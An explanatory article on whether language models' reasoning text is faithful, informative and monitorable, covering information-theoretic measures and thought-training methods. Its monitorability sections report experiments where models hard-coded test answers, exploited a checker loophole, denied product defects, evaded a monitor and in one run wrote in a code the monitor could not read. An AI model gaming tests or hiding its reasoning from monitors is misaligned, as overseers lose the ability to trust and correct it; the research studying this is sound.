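# Interpreting the reasoning text that language models write: what it reveals, what it predicts and what it leaves out

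## What reasoning text is and four questions to ask of it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. When a user asks it a question, it often writes intermediate working before it answers. This working is its reasoning text, which researchers also call a chain of thought. It is an open question whether reasoning text records how the model reached its answer, though people tend to read it that way, as a teacher reads a pupil's working. Researchers have tested reasoning text in several ways, and a good result on one test is easy to mistake for a good result on another.

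In one maths problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three for breakfast, bakes four into muffins and sells the rest at the farmers' market for 2 dollars each. How much does she make a day? She has 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs left to sell, so she makes 18 dollars. The problem comes from GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school maths problems described in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Human writers composed the problems, which each take between two and eight steps to solve.

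### Tokens and base models

Software first cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. The model takes a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Quiet-STaR* (2024), a paper about training models to insert short thoughts into web text, gives the example of "the person is run-", after which nearly all the probability should go to "ing".

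A base model has learned only to predict the next token. Its developers gather a very large body of text, mostly web pages, and run the model over it. At each position they compare the model's prediction with the token that came next, and they adjust the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make that token more probable. Training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where xₜ is the token at position t. This sum does not depend on whether the text is true, so a web page with a botched calculation counts the same as a page with a correct one.

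The effect is visible in the ducks problem. An appendix to *Quiet-STaR* prints five attempts at it by Mistral 7B, a base model with about 7 billion parameters. Their answers are 24, 18, 12, 5 and 720 dollars. The attempt that reached 18 then posed a new exercise, numbered 66, about Janet's weekly earnings, presumably because web pages with one exercise usually have more. A copy of the model with extra training on mathematical web pages ended one attempt with the code for a "Show Solution" button. Chat models, which developers train further to follow requests, write less stray text. In a sample from *In Good GRACEs* (2025), Gemma-2-9B Instruct adds up the 7 eggs Janet uses, subtracts them from 16, multiplies by 2 and stops at 18.

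### How written text can affect what follows

A model produces one token per run. To get a longer text, the program appends the new token to the input and runs the model again on the whole sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where S₀ is the user's input, M is one run of the model and ⊕ means appending. The tokens are all that carries over from one run to the next. (Real systems do store some internal values to save time, but the model could recompute every one of them from the tokens.) So once the model has written that 9 eggs remain, that 9 is part of the input to every later run, and it can shape the answer.

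Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and between resets the person can read the board and add one word. Anyone would jot down intermediate results. But the person might also do several sums mentally before writing one number, or use abbreviations that a visitor wouldn't understand. A visitor who sees a 9 on the board can't tell whether the person subtracted 3 and then 4, subtracted 7 at once, or remembered the number from somewhere.

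Reasoning text helps because the network's fixed number of layers limits how much work it can do in a single run. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, that feeding the output back in lets the depth of the computation grow with the length of the text. In theory, the network can then solve some step-by-step problems that it could not solve in one run.

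### From prompts to reasoning models

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the GSM8K test problems when they trained it to write out full solutions, but only 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer directly.

A few months later Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to write out steps without any training. They put eight worked examples into the prompt, the text that the user supplies, and the model imitated them. This raised the accuracy of PaLM 540B, a large Google model of the time, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K. In two controls, the model wrote either a row of dots in place of the steps or the steps after the answer. Neither did noticeably better than ordinary prompting, which suggests that in these models the content of the steps mattered and had to come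 before the answer, so that the model could use it as input. Wei and colleagues called the text "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but added in the same sentence that fully characterising the computation behind an answer remained an open question, a caveat that later readers have often left out.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then showed that the worked examples were unnecessary. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. Their procedure makes the feedback loop explicit, because they ran the model once to get the steps, pasted the steps after the question, added "Therefore, the answer is" and ran it again. But on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, adding the phrase lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%.

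A reasoning model needs no such phrase. Developers make one by applying reinforcement learning to a model already trained on web text. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a checker scores the final answers, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, name OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as early examples, and note that developers also make smaller reasoning models by training them to imitate the texts of larger ones. The texts are long, with false starts and passages that express doubt about earlier steps or revise them.

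If the score depends only on the final answer, the steps don't have to be true or even readable, as long as they help. Levy and colleagues illustrate the danger with a program that adds 10 to every intermediate number it stores and subtracts 10 again when it reads the number back. A model that did this in the duck problem would write that 19 eggs are left for market instead of 9, and would still answer 18 dollars. The example shows only that this is possible, and they suggest that training on ordinary language may push models towards using words in their ordinary sense.

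### The path that goes around the text

A simple causal graph, in which each arrow means "can influence", has three arrows:

- prompt → reasoning text
- reasoning text → answer
- prompt → answer

The same structure appears in the formula that *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) uses for the probability of a text and an answer together. In simplified form:

p(text, answer | prompt) = p(text | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, text)

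The last factor still includes the prompt, so the model can use both the original question and the reasoning steps when it writes its answer. It may work from the question alone, in which case the reasoning text can be correct and relevant without affecting the answer.

*Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) describes the two routes with terms from causal statistics. The direct effect is the problem's influence on the answer when the reasoning text is held fixed, and the indirect effect is the influence that passes through the text. Suppose an experimenter changes the number of eggs in the prompt to 20 but keeps the old reasoning text, which ends with 9 eggs for sale. A model that relies on the text will answer 18 dollars, while one that works from the changed prompt will answer 26.

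Which route dominates depends on the model and the task. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) sorted pairs of models and tasks by what influenced the answer, and found that the instruction influenced it directly in a significant portion of them. In an extension of that work, Fu and colleagues replaced GPT-4's written steps with random ones. Its accuracy fell from 81.6% to 4.0% on multiplication, but only from 99.8% to 99.4% on addition and from 94.6% to 93.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. GPT-4 evidently needed its steps for multiplication but could do without them for most grade-school problems. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) measured the effects of both routes when the prompt contained a planted cue to the answer, and found that the balance between them changed even with the form of the cue.

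*CASE* (2026) tries to cut the direct arrow from the instruction to the answer by blocking the answer tokens from drawing on the internal states of the instruction tokens. Information from the instruction can still reach the answer, because the network has already encoded some of it in the internal states of the reasoning text.

### Four questions

**Is the text informative?** For a model, the usual measure is information gain, the rise in the log-probability of what follows when the model also has the reasoning text. If a model gives "18" a probability of 0.2 from the question alone and 0.9 after the steps, the gain is log₂(0.9/0.2), or about 2.2 bits. Being informative to a person is something else. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, had people answer a question, read a model's text and answer again. They counted a text as useful only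 if it turned a wrong answer into a right one, and on two sets of questions just 18% and 15% of texts did. The count is strict, since it gives no credit for helping someone who was right already, and the models were much weaker than today's. Still, whether the model had answered correctly bore almost no relation to whether its text was useful. (The word "rationale" in the title means text that the model writes. In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (2021) it means a small set of earlier tokens that is enough to produce the same prediction.)

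**Does it show recurring patterns?** Researchers can collect thousands of texts and count how often models restate the problem, set a subgoal, check a result or go back. In most solutions to the ducks problem, the model subtracts and then multiplies. Such counts describe how models write, but they can't alone show whether any of these patterns affect the answer.

**Does it predict the output?** A person or another program reads the text and guesses what the model will output. The accuracy of the guess depends heavily on how much of the text they read. In the first of Mistral's five attempts, the model works out that 9 eggs remain, then multiplies 12 by 2 and answers 24 dollars. A reader who stopped at the 9 would have guessed 18, but reading as far as the 12 would have been enough to guess 24.

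**Does it explain the output?** An explanation has to identify what caused the answer. Mistral's text does not account for the 12. Since 16 − 4 is 12, the model may have failed to subtract the breakfast eggs, but that is a reader's guess. A model that saw this widely reprinted problem in training could simply recall the 18 and still write out the subtraction and multiplication correctly. Its text would teach a child how to solve the problem, follow the common pattern and let anyone predict the answer, but it would be false as an explanation of where the model's answer came from.

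Prediction and explanation are the easiest two to confuse, because a text that agrees with the answer looks like the reason for it. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models rely on checklists they fill in before giving a verdict. In a fact-checking task, the verdict agreed with the model's own checklist about 72% of the time, averaged across twelve models. In only about 49% of cases did the verdict both agree with the checklist and change correctly when the experimenters edited it. Checklists are more rigid than free reasoning text, but the gap shows why agreement is weak evidence of reliance.

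### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard terms for this last difficulty come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. The recalled 18, with its flawless working, is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give a more serious example, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual basis for it. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, because it invites unwarranted trust.

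They wrote before chain-of-thought prompting, largely about methods that explain a prediction after the fact, such as highlighting the words that supposedly mattered. Reasoning text comes before the answer and can help produce it, so it can be unfaithful in two ways. The model may not have used the steps, or it may have used them along with something the text leaves out, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably 24. Hint tests check for the second kind by planting such a remark and seeing whether the text mentions it.

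Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judges should have no part in measuring faithfulness, because the judges' ratings measure plausibility instead. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's process would already understand the process and would not need the explanation.

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) supports this with an experiment on reasoning texts for GSM8K maths problems. The researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time to see whether the model would then write a different next sentence. Eighty people tried to pick, from four candidates, the sentence whose removal changed the next one. They were right 29% of the time, little better than the 25% expected from guessing, even though they could easily do the sums themselves. In one text the model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the sentence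 that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not the earlier sentence that gave the figure of 60 metres. Deleting a filler phrase like this can change what the model writes next without changing how it gets to the answer, so people might still judge correctly which facts the answer rests on.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the full computation leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore wanted researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and kind of input. For example, the faithfulness of GPT-4's steps would differ between multiplication and the problem about Janet's ducks.

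## Measuring how much information the text carries

For a single thought z, written after a context x and before the text o, the information gain is

gain(z) = log p(o | x, z) − log p(o | x)

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a gain of one bit means that the thought doubled the probability of what came next. (Many papers use natural logarithms. Their unit, the nat, is about 1.44 bits.)

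Suppose a model is reading a web page and gives the actual next token a probability of 0.10. It writes a thought, and the probability rises to 0.40, a gain of 2 bits. On another attempt, it writes a different thought and the probability falls to 0.05, a loss of 1 bit. If the model writes both thoughts equally often, the average gain is 0.5 bits.

One could instead average the two predictions before taking the logarithm. The mean of 0.40 and 0.05 is 0.225, and going from 0.10 to 0.225 is a gain of about 1.17 bits. The same pair of thoughts then looks more than twice as useful, because the good prediction offsets the bad one before the logarithm is applied, which would otherwise magnify the bad one.

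### What the average gain measures

In *RLP*, Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) trained base models to write thoughts, using information gain as the reward, and proved two propositions about that reward.

The first proposition concerns cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens that really come next, which ordinary training on web text lowers. Hatamizadeh and colleagues show that the expected gain from a thought equals the cross-entropy without the thought minus the cross-entropy with it. Say that on pages of a certain kind the next token is "dollars" 80% of the time and "euros" 20% of the time. A model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has a cross-entropy of 1 bit. If a thought moves the model to 0.8 and 0.2, the cross-entropy drops to 0.72 bits. Token by token, the thought gains 0.68 bits when "dollars" comes next and loses 1.32 bits when "euros" does, and the weighted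 average of the two is the same 0.28 bits. So a thought can look good on one token by luck, but over many tokens it has a positive average only if it improved the predictions. (In RLP the prediction without a thought comes from a slightly out-of-date copy of the model, so a measured gain may include a little of what the model has learned since.)

The second proposition explains the gap between 0.5 and 1.17 bits. The average gain can never exceed the gain from averaging the predictions over all the thoughts the model might write, because the mean of the logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the mean (Jensen's inequality). The two gains are equal only when every thought gives the next token the same probability, for example when the model ignores its thoughts. The average gain is therefore a cautious estimate, and a low value is weak evidence that the thoughts are useless. If the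 second thought had lowered the probability to 0.02 instead of 0.05, the average gain would have been −0.16 bits, but averaging the two predictions would still have doubled the probability of the right token.

### Why an ideal predictor would gain nothing

The model writes its thought from the context alone, before it sees the next token. Hatamizadeh and colleagues point out in a proof that the thought and the true next token are therefore statistically independent given the context. This means the thought adds no information about the token beyond what the context contains.

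An ideal predictor gives every token its true probability given the context. In the currency example, those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, which give a cross-entropy of 0.72 bits, the lowest possible. If a thought moved the prediction to 0.9 and 0.1, the predictor's loss would fall by 0.17 bits four times out of five and rise by 1 bit one time in five, an average increase of 0.06 bits.

Real models can gain from a written thought because they don't get everything out of the context in a single run. The answer to the problem about Janet's ducks follows with certainty from the question, so an ideal predictor would give 18 a probability of 1 straight away, while a real model may have to write out the subtraction first. The question already contains the facts, and writing out the steps gives the model more computation to work with. Information gain therefore depends as much on how far the model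 falls short of an ideal predictor as on the quality of the thought, and the same thought should help a stronger model less.

OpenAI researchers report a pattern that fits this in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Base models with lower perplexity, which means they predict text better, are also better at reasoning without writing anything down. Such models don't necessarily gain less from writing, since their written reasoning may have improved just as much.

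### From the next token to the model's own answer

When a model answers a question, it produces the output itself, and it does so after reading its own reasoning text. Text and output can now depend on each other even when the prompt is fixed. The usual measure of that dependence is the conditional mutual information I(Z;O|X), where X is the prompt, Z the reasoning text and O the output. It is the average of

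log p(O | X, Z) − log p(O | X)

over the texts and outputs that the model really produces. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, describe it as the uncertainty about the output before reading the text minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

The formula looks like the one for information gain, but p(O | X) is now the model's prediction averaged over all the texts it might write, whereas before it was the prediction the model would make without writing any. If the two thoughts from before are equally common reasoning texts, and the model outputs a certain token 40% of the time after one and 5% after the other, the baseline probability of that token is 0.225. If we record only whether the model outputs that token, the mutual information is 0.14 bits. Unlike the average information gain, mutual information can't be negative.

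The change of baseline can also reduce the measured information to zero. If a model always answers 18 to the ducks problem after writing out its steps, but seldom does without them, its texts have a large gain over writing nothing. Yet their mutual information with the answer is zero, because the answer never varies. Mutual information is limited by how much the answer can vary, so no text can carry more than 2 bits about the answer to a question with four options. Jin and colleagues give another limit, the number of tokens in the text times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. That limit hardly ever matters, since with 50,000 possible tokens a single token can carry more than 15 bits.

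Jin and colleagues also note that mutual information equals the improvement in prediction only for an optimal decoder, one that makes the best possible use of the text. Such a decoder could disregard bad reasoning, but real models often can't. In their experiments on programming problems, asking models to think step by step often lowered the share of programs that passed every test. But they used accuracy as a stand-in for mutual information, which they did not measure.

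### What a reader can learn from the text

Much of the interest in I(Z;O|X) comes from monitoring, in which a person or a second program (the monitor) reads the reasoning text to predict some property of the output, such as whether a piece of code cheats on its tests. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, worked out when the text can help. They compare the best possible monitor that sees the prompt and the text with the best possible monitor that sees only the prompt. Writing Y for the property and δ for the difference in accuracy, they prove that

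0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X))

with the information in nats. If the text carries 0.02 nats about the property, reading it can add at most 20 percentage points of accuracy. If it carries none, reading it adds nothing.

The property depends only on the output and the prompt, so information about the property is a part of the information about the output:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

Monitoring therefore requires positive mutual information between the text and the output. If the left side is zero, both terms on the right are also zero, and no monitor can learn anything from the text about any property of the output.

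A text can carry information about a program without helping a reader predict whether the program cheats. It might only reveal which variable names the program will use, for example. Even information about cheating may not change the reader's best guess. If 10% of all programs cheat, and 30% of those with the most suspicious texts do, the best guess is still "no cheating" for every program, so reading the texts doesn't improve accuracy.

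Actual monitors perform worse than the best possible one, and Anwar and colleagues attribute this to two errors that add together. The "information gap" is the difference between what the monitor predicts the model will do after a given text and what the model does. It is large if the model writes in a private code, and it disappears if the model serves as its own monitor. The "elicitation error" is the monitor's failure to recognise the property it is checking for even when it can predict the output, for instance because a persuasive excuse in the text misleads it. Anwar and colleagues expect the elicitation error to be the larger one at present, because they consider current models poor at hiding messages in their text.

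Their experiments suggest that reasoning text can lose information even when no monitor is involved in training. They trained small models on tasks with a loophole, including hard maths problems where the checker accepted any negative number as correct. The maths model came to write plausible working followed by a negative number. Mutual information fell, and so did the accuracy of a monitor that the researchers applied to the texts. When they also rewarded models for getting past the monitor, mutual information and monitor accuracy fell together on the maths task (a rank correlation of 0.87) and on a programming task (0.93). On a third task, translating mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, the two were nearly unrelated (−0.1), so mutual information is not a dependable substitute for testing a monitor.

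### Rewarding informative text

Averaging over every text a model might write is infeasible, so Anwar and colleagues estimate I(Z;O|X) from a group of texts for the same prompt, 16 in most of their first experiments. For each output, they take its log-probability after its own text and subtract the logarithm of its average probability after all the texts in the group. Because the group includes the output's own text, this difference can't exceed log₂ 16, or 4 bits per output, when there are 16 texts.

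A later paper by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), *Monitorability Is Trainable*, uses this estimate as the reward in a separate stage of training. The reward is higher when a text makes the output that follows it more predictable than the model's other texts do. In a post of the same title, Bakker and Anwar (2026) stress that the method needs no labels and no monitor, so it avoids training the model against a monitor. The researchers also concentrate the training on the least informative texts. They penalise changes in the output that follows a given text, which discourages the model from inventing a private code.

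To measure consistency, they had another model, GPT-5.4, judge whether each output followed the final conclusion or plan in the reasoning text. Agreement rose most, from 6.8% to 78.6%, in a model that they had first trained to pass the visible tests on programming problems while evading a monitor. Before the new training, this model often described a general algorithm and then hard-coded the test answers in its program. In a customer-support model that had learned to deny product defects, agreement rose from 70.5% to 100%. Both models started out with deliberately damaged reasoning text, which left a lot of room for improvement. In an undamaged model, agreement rose by 9.3 percentage points on HarmBench and 6.5 on StrongREJECT, two collections of harmful requests, and did not change on a third, SORRY-Bench.

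Agreement can rise because the text starts to describe the cheating or because the model stops cheating. In the programming model, agreement rose largely because the model cheated less, with the share of cheating programs falling from 86.3% to 26.6%. Anwar and colleagues then gave the newly trained model's texts to the old version of the model. The old version wrote correct programs 47.6% of the time after these texts, compared with 12.0% after its own. So the training had mostly changed which texts the model wrote, and the old version could already turn texts like these into correct code.

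A monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheating, up from 1.4%. It caught only 3.9% of the cheating by a comparison model that was rewarded simply for writing more and wrote texts of about the same length. Cutting the text short and forcing an answer also changed the outcome more than before in both damaged models. This is some evidence that the text had gained influence over the output, though not on the safety benchmarks.

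### High scores without an explanation

Suppose a model chooses option A half the time and option B half the time, and opens its reasoning text by naming its choice. Anyone who reads the first line can predict the output perfectly, so the text carries the full bit of information about the output, but it contains nothing about why the model chose that option. Anwar and colleagues note in their first paper that a text that quotes the output, or justifies it after the fact, also has positive mutual information with the output.

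The later paper tests how well a bare answer scores. It uses 50 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and keeps the trained model's final output fixed while changing the text before it. Scores are in thousandths of a nat per token of output.

| Text before the output | Score |
|---|---|
| The model's own reasoning | 100.1 |
| The answer alone | 102.7 |
| The model's own reasoning, then the answer | 105.1 |
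| Reasoning from another question, then the answer | −105.9 |

The first three scores have standard errors of about 9, so the bare answer did about as well as the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues find this reassuring because a model in training would gain little by dropping its reasoning. But it also means that the score can't distinguish a worked solution from a bare answer, which is a problem for anyone trying to interpret the text. In the last row, irrelevant reasoning made the right output much less likely even with the answer beside it, so the model does not simply find the answer and copy it.

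Models copy answers into their reasoning when they have a reason to. In the first paper, the researchers told a model that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of texts with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, and the estimated information rose by about a quarter. But copying does not seem to explain the monitoring results on the programming problems. When the researchers deleted the copied passages, the monitor caught 35.6% of the cheating programs, down from 37.4%.

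Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, ask that a reasoning text carry information about the answer and that its steps correspond to the steps of the computation that produced the answer. An answer given early meets only the first requirement.

Mutual information also does not depend on what the words mean. Anwar and colleagues give a toy example in which half of a model's texts describe cheating and half describe honest work. If an honest program follows every description of cheating, and a cheating program follows every description of honest work, the text carries one bit of information, as much as if all the descriptions were true.

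One of their early experiments produced an extreme case of information that outsiders could not read. They rewarded a small model for solving simple equations while convincing a monitor that it would get them wrong, and added the reward for mutual information. In one of five runs, the model began writing in a kind of code. This run had by far the highest mutual information, though the model became much worse at solving the equations. The researchers computed the score from the model's own predictions, so it could be high even though the monitor could not decode the text.

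## Thoughts trained to predict web text

Web pages leave out much of the reasoning that connects one sentence to the next. A proof skips steps, and a recipe may not include the reason the butter has to be cold. A model that could fill such gaps should predict the rest of the page better. Several groups have therefore trained models to write thoughts in the middle of ordinary text, with better prediction as the reward. In the purest versions, the training doesn't specify what a good thought looks like, so the thoughts reflect both what kind of text helps a model predict and the habits the model had before.

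### A thought after every token

This line of research starts with *Quiet-STaR* in 2024. In an earlier method called STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a model attempted questions and then trained on the reasoning that had led it to correct answers. Web text has no questions, so Quiet-STaR uses the words that come next as the answer.

First, the model writes a thought after every token of a passage. Writing these thoughts one token at a time would be very slow, since a 256-token passage with 16-token thoughts would take 4,096 runs. But a single run yields a prediction at every position, so the researchers draw one token from each prediction and get the first token of all 256 thoughts at once. Each of these tokens begins a separate thought, so after "the", "cat" and "sat" they might be "orange", "saw" and "down". The researchers then run the model again with a mask that lets each new token draw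 only on the text before it and the earlier tokens of its own thought. Sixteen runs complete all the thoughts. Two special tokens mark where a thought starts and ends. Both begin training with the internal values of the em dash, which often marks a pause in ordinary writing.

At first the thoughts make prediction worse, because the model has never seen text with such interruptions. A small extra network, the mixing head, softens the change. It takes the model's internal states with and without the thought and outputs a weight w. The final prediction then uses

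w × (scores after the thought) + (1 − w) × (scores without the thought)

where the scores are the numbers that the model converts into probabilities. When the researchers removed the mixing head and used only the prediction after the thought, the model quickly learned to ignore its thoughts, and it got no better at any other task.

At each position the model writes at least two thoughts, and the reward compares them. A thought's reward is the log-probability of the next few real tokens after that thought, minus the logarithm of their average probability over all the thoughts at that position. In the earlier example, the right token had a probability of 0.40 after the first thought and 0.05 after the second. The average is 0.225, so the first thought gets a reward of 0.83 bits and the second −2.17 bits. Training makes thoughts like the first more likely.

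A positive reward doesn't mean that a thought helped. If the model would have given the right token a probability of 0.50 without thinking, both thoughts made the prediction worse, yet the first still receives its reward of 0.83 bits. The researchers also dropped the negative rewards because training was more stable without them, and they acknowledge that this may introduce some bias. It probably favors thoughts that commit to a guess, since they are rewarded if the guess is right and not penalized if it is wrong.

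### Which tokens improved

The researchers trained Mistral 7B on OpenWebMath, a collection of technical web pages, and then tested it on question-answering tasks without training it on those tasks. The model wrote hidden thoughts but no visible steps. Its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA. Training on C4, a more general collection of web pages, raised accuracy to 8.1% on GSM8K and 42.6% on CommonsenseQA. Longer thoughts gave larger improvements, although in several runs accuracy eventually began to fall as training continued.

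Hidden thoughts also helped when the model wrote out its working. They raised accuracy on 128 GSM8K problems from 40.6% to 47.7%, where the model's answer to each problem was the most common one from eight attempts.

Extra computation alone could in principle explain such gains. An earlier method gave the model extra computation without words by inserting a single "pause" token where *Quiet-STaR* inserts a thought. It raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA only from 26.9% to 28.8% and lowered it on GSM8K. This suggests that the words contribute something, though the comparison is loose because the pause-token models were also trained on the test tasks and a pause is shorter than a thought.

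The thoughts made a small fraction of hard tokens much easier to predict, but most tokens gained nothing, so prediction barely improved on average. Part of the reason is that tokens that are already easy to predict have little room to improve. Because no probability exceeds 1, a token with a probability of 0.99 can gain at most 0.015 bits, while a token at 0.05 can gain up to 4.3 bits. If five tokens in a hundred gain one bit each and the rest gain nothing, the average gain is 0.05 bits. The thoughts seemed to help most where the model had to recall something, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof.

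### Reading the thoughts

The printed examples from OpenWebMath are thoughts that had helped the model predict, so they don't show what a typical thought looks like. One comes from a page about how magnesium and nitrogen form magnesium nitride. After the words "magnesium nitride can be", the model's thought opens with a stray "1 --" and then starts to write out the reaction, Mg + N₂ →. The page continues "formed by heating the metal". The researchers think the model recalled that magnesium is the starting material, which made it easier to predict that the first step is to heat it. But the question at the top of the page already contains the equation, so the model may have only copied it.

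Some of the most useful thoughts resemble the words that follow. After "The first of these tends to", the model wrote "in some sense - to be the more difficult", and the page continued with "trickiest for students". The thought roughly matches the continuation but includes no reason why the first task should be harder.

The reward does not depend on how readable a thought is. When the researchers scored thoughts on more of the tokens that followed, the thoughts seemed more coherent to them, but scoring more than two tokens ahead did not improve accuracy on the test questions.

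*Quiet-STaR* warns that nobody can know whether the thoughts accurately represent the model's internal processing. It adds that it is unclear what anyone should use them for, apart from improving prediction.

### Guessing the next token outright

In Reinforcement Pre-Training, a method from Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), the model reasons at length before predicting how the text continues. For each position in the text, it writes eight pieces of reasoning, each ending in a prediction. The reward depends only on the prediction, and is 1 if the prediction matches the start of the real continuation and 0 if it doesn't.

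Dong and colleagues argue that a model can exploit the reward in *Quiet-STaR* by repeating the target token in the thought. But the model writes the thought before it sees the target, so it can only do this by guessing correctly, which their own method also asks it to do. The two rewards still favour different thoughts. In the currency example, where "dollars" comes next 80% of the time, the best policy under their all-or-nothing reward is to guess "dollars" every time. The reward in *Quiet-STaR* is based on log-probability, so it falls on average if a thought makes the model too sure of "dollars".

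To test the method, they measured next-token accuracy on 200 samples of competition mathematics kept out of training. They sorted positions by entropy, a measure of how unsure the model was about the next token. Even the "easy" set contains only positions with entropy above 0.5, so it leaves out the tokens that the model was nearly certain of. The figures are percentages of correct predictions.

| How the model predicted | Easy | Medium | Hard |
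|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, before the new training | 41.60 | 29.46 | 20.43 |
| After reasoning, before the new training | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| After reasoning, with the new training | 45.11 | 33.56 | 23.75 |

The starting model was a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on reasoning texts from DeepSeek-R1. Yet when it wrote reasoning, it lost nearly all its ability to predict the next token. The wording of the prompt explains a small part of this, since single-attempt accuracy ranged from 3.0% to 6.0% across seven versions. A more likely explanation is that the model had learned to reason towards the solution of a problem, which is a different task from predicting how a particular writer continued.

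Training raised accuracy on the easy set by almost 42 points, but about 38 of those points only reversed the drop that reasoning had caused. That left an advantage of 3.5 points over direct prediction. Some of this advantage could come from practice on competition mathematics, because the comparison does not include the trained model predicting directly.

The sample thoughts are long and hesitant. One is about a page on the length of vectors that breaks off after "we can go over some". The model considers "examples", "steps" and "methods" as the next word. It also refers to "the user", although a web page has no user, presumably out of habit from answering people's requests. (Dong and colleagues also counted keywords in such thoughts, and found far more guesses and hypotheses than when the starting model solves problems.)

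In another sample, the text stops at "Scale the small circle by a factor of". The reasoning reaches 30/13 as the probable next number, but confused remarks follow, and it ends with the word "space" repeated dozens of times. Someone who stopped reading at 30/13 would have expected a different output.

The results cover a narrow range of text. The training data were 4,428 competition problems with their solutions, and the researchers trained only on tokens that were hard for a smaller model to predict. The starting model could already reason, so the results don't show whether the method works on a base model.

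The new method affected problem solving more than prediction. On a separate set of problems, it raised the model's score from 51.2% to 56.3%, while ordinary next-token training on the same mathematical text lowered it to 10.7%. Ordinary training may have weakened the model's habit of reasoning before it answers, which the new method keeps in use.

### One rewarded token per document

Hatamizadeh and colleagues started from base models. In their method, RLP, the no-thought baseline comes from a copy of the model whose parameters are averaged with the current model's at each step, with 99.9% of the weight on the old values and 0.1% on the current ones. The information-gain reward could apply to every token, but thoughts can run to 2,048 tokens, so the researchers chose one token at random in each document and had the model write 16 thoughts there.

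The baseline influences training less than this description suggests. Before each update, the researchers subtract the average reward of the 16 thoughts from each thought's reward. All 16 share a baseline, so it cancels out, and the update depends only on how the thoughts compare with one another, much as in *Quiet-STaR*. Hatamizadeh and colleagues credit the slow baseline with preventing the model from exploiting the reward, but when they varied its speed, the overall score stayed between 38.8 and 39.5.

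The paper does discuss one consequence of comparing thoughts with one another. In its example, four thoughts have rewards of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30. All four are worse than no thought, but training still makes the last one more likely. The paper argues that shifting probability from worse thoughts to better ones raises the average reward, and that the better ones may become useful in time. The baseline is still needed to tell whether they have.

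For the main experiment they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model, on documents with a billion tokens in total. Its overall score on mathematics and science tests was 30.32 before training, 30.85 after ordinary further training on the same tokens, and 36.03 after RLP. (The published mathematics average divides the sum of five test scores by six. Dividing by five gives overall scores of 31.9, 32.9 and 38.1, and the gaps between them hardly change.)

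Most of RLP's lead over ordinary training comes from the science tests, which count twice in the overall score because the researchers scored them in two ways. On the five mathematics tests, RLP's average was only about one point higher. Part of the lead also exists because ordinary training made the model worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The MMLU score fell from 50.1 to 42.0 with ordinary training and rose to 56.1 with RLP.

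RLP also uses much more computation per token. In a comparison that adjusted for this by giving the ordinary method 6 billion tokens and RLP 170 million, RLP scored 43.4 and the ordinary method scored 38.0. In another comparison, with the same number of rewarded tokens, RLP scored 42.9 and Reinforcement Pre-Training scored 35.7.

Thoughts need enough tokens to be useful. With a limit of 64 tokens, the overall score on a similar set of tests was 11.5, below the untrained model's 34.0. The score rose to 38.9 with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 42.2 with 2,048, but a limit of 4,096 added almost nothing. Short thoughts did help in *Quiet-STaR*, but that method has a mixing head, which can reduce the influence of a bad thought.

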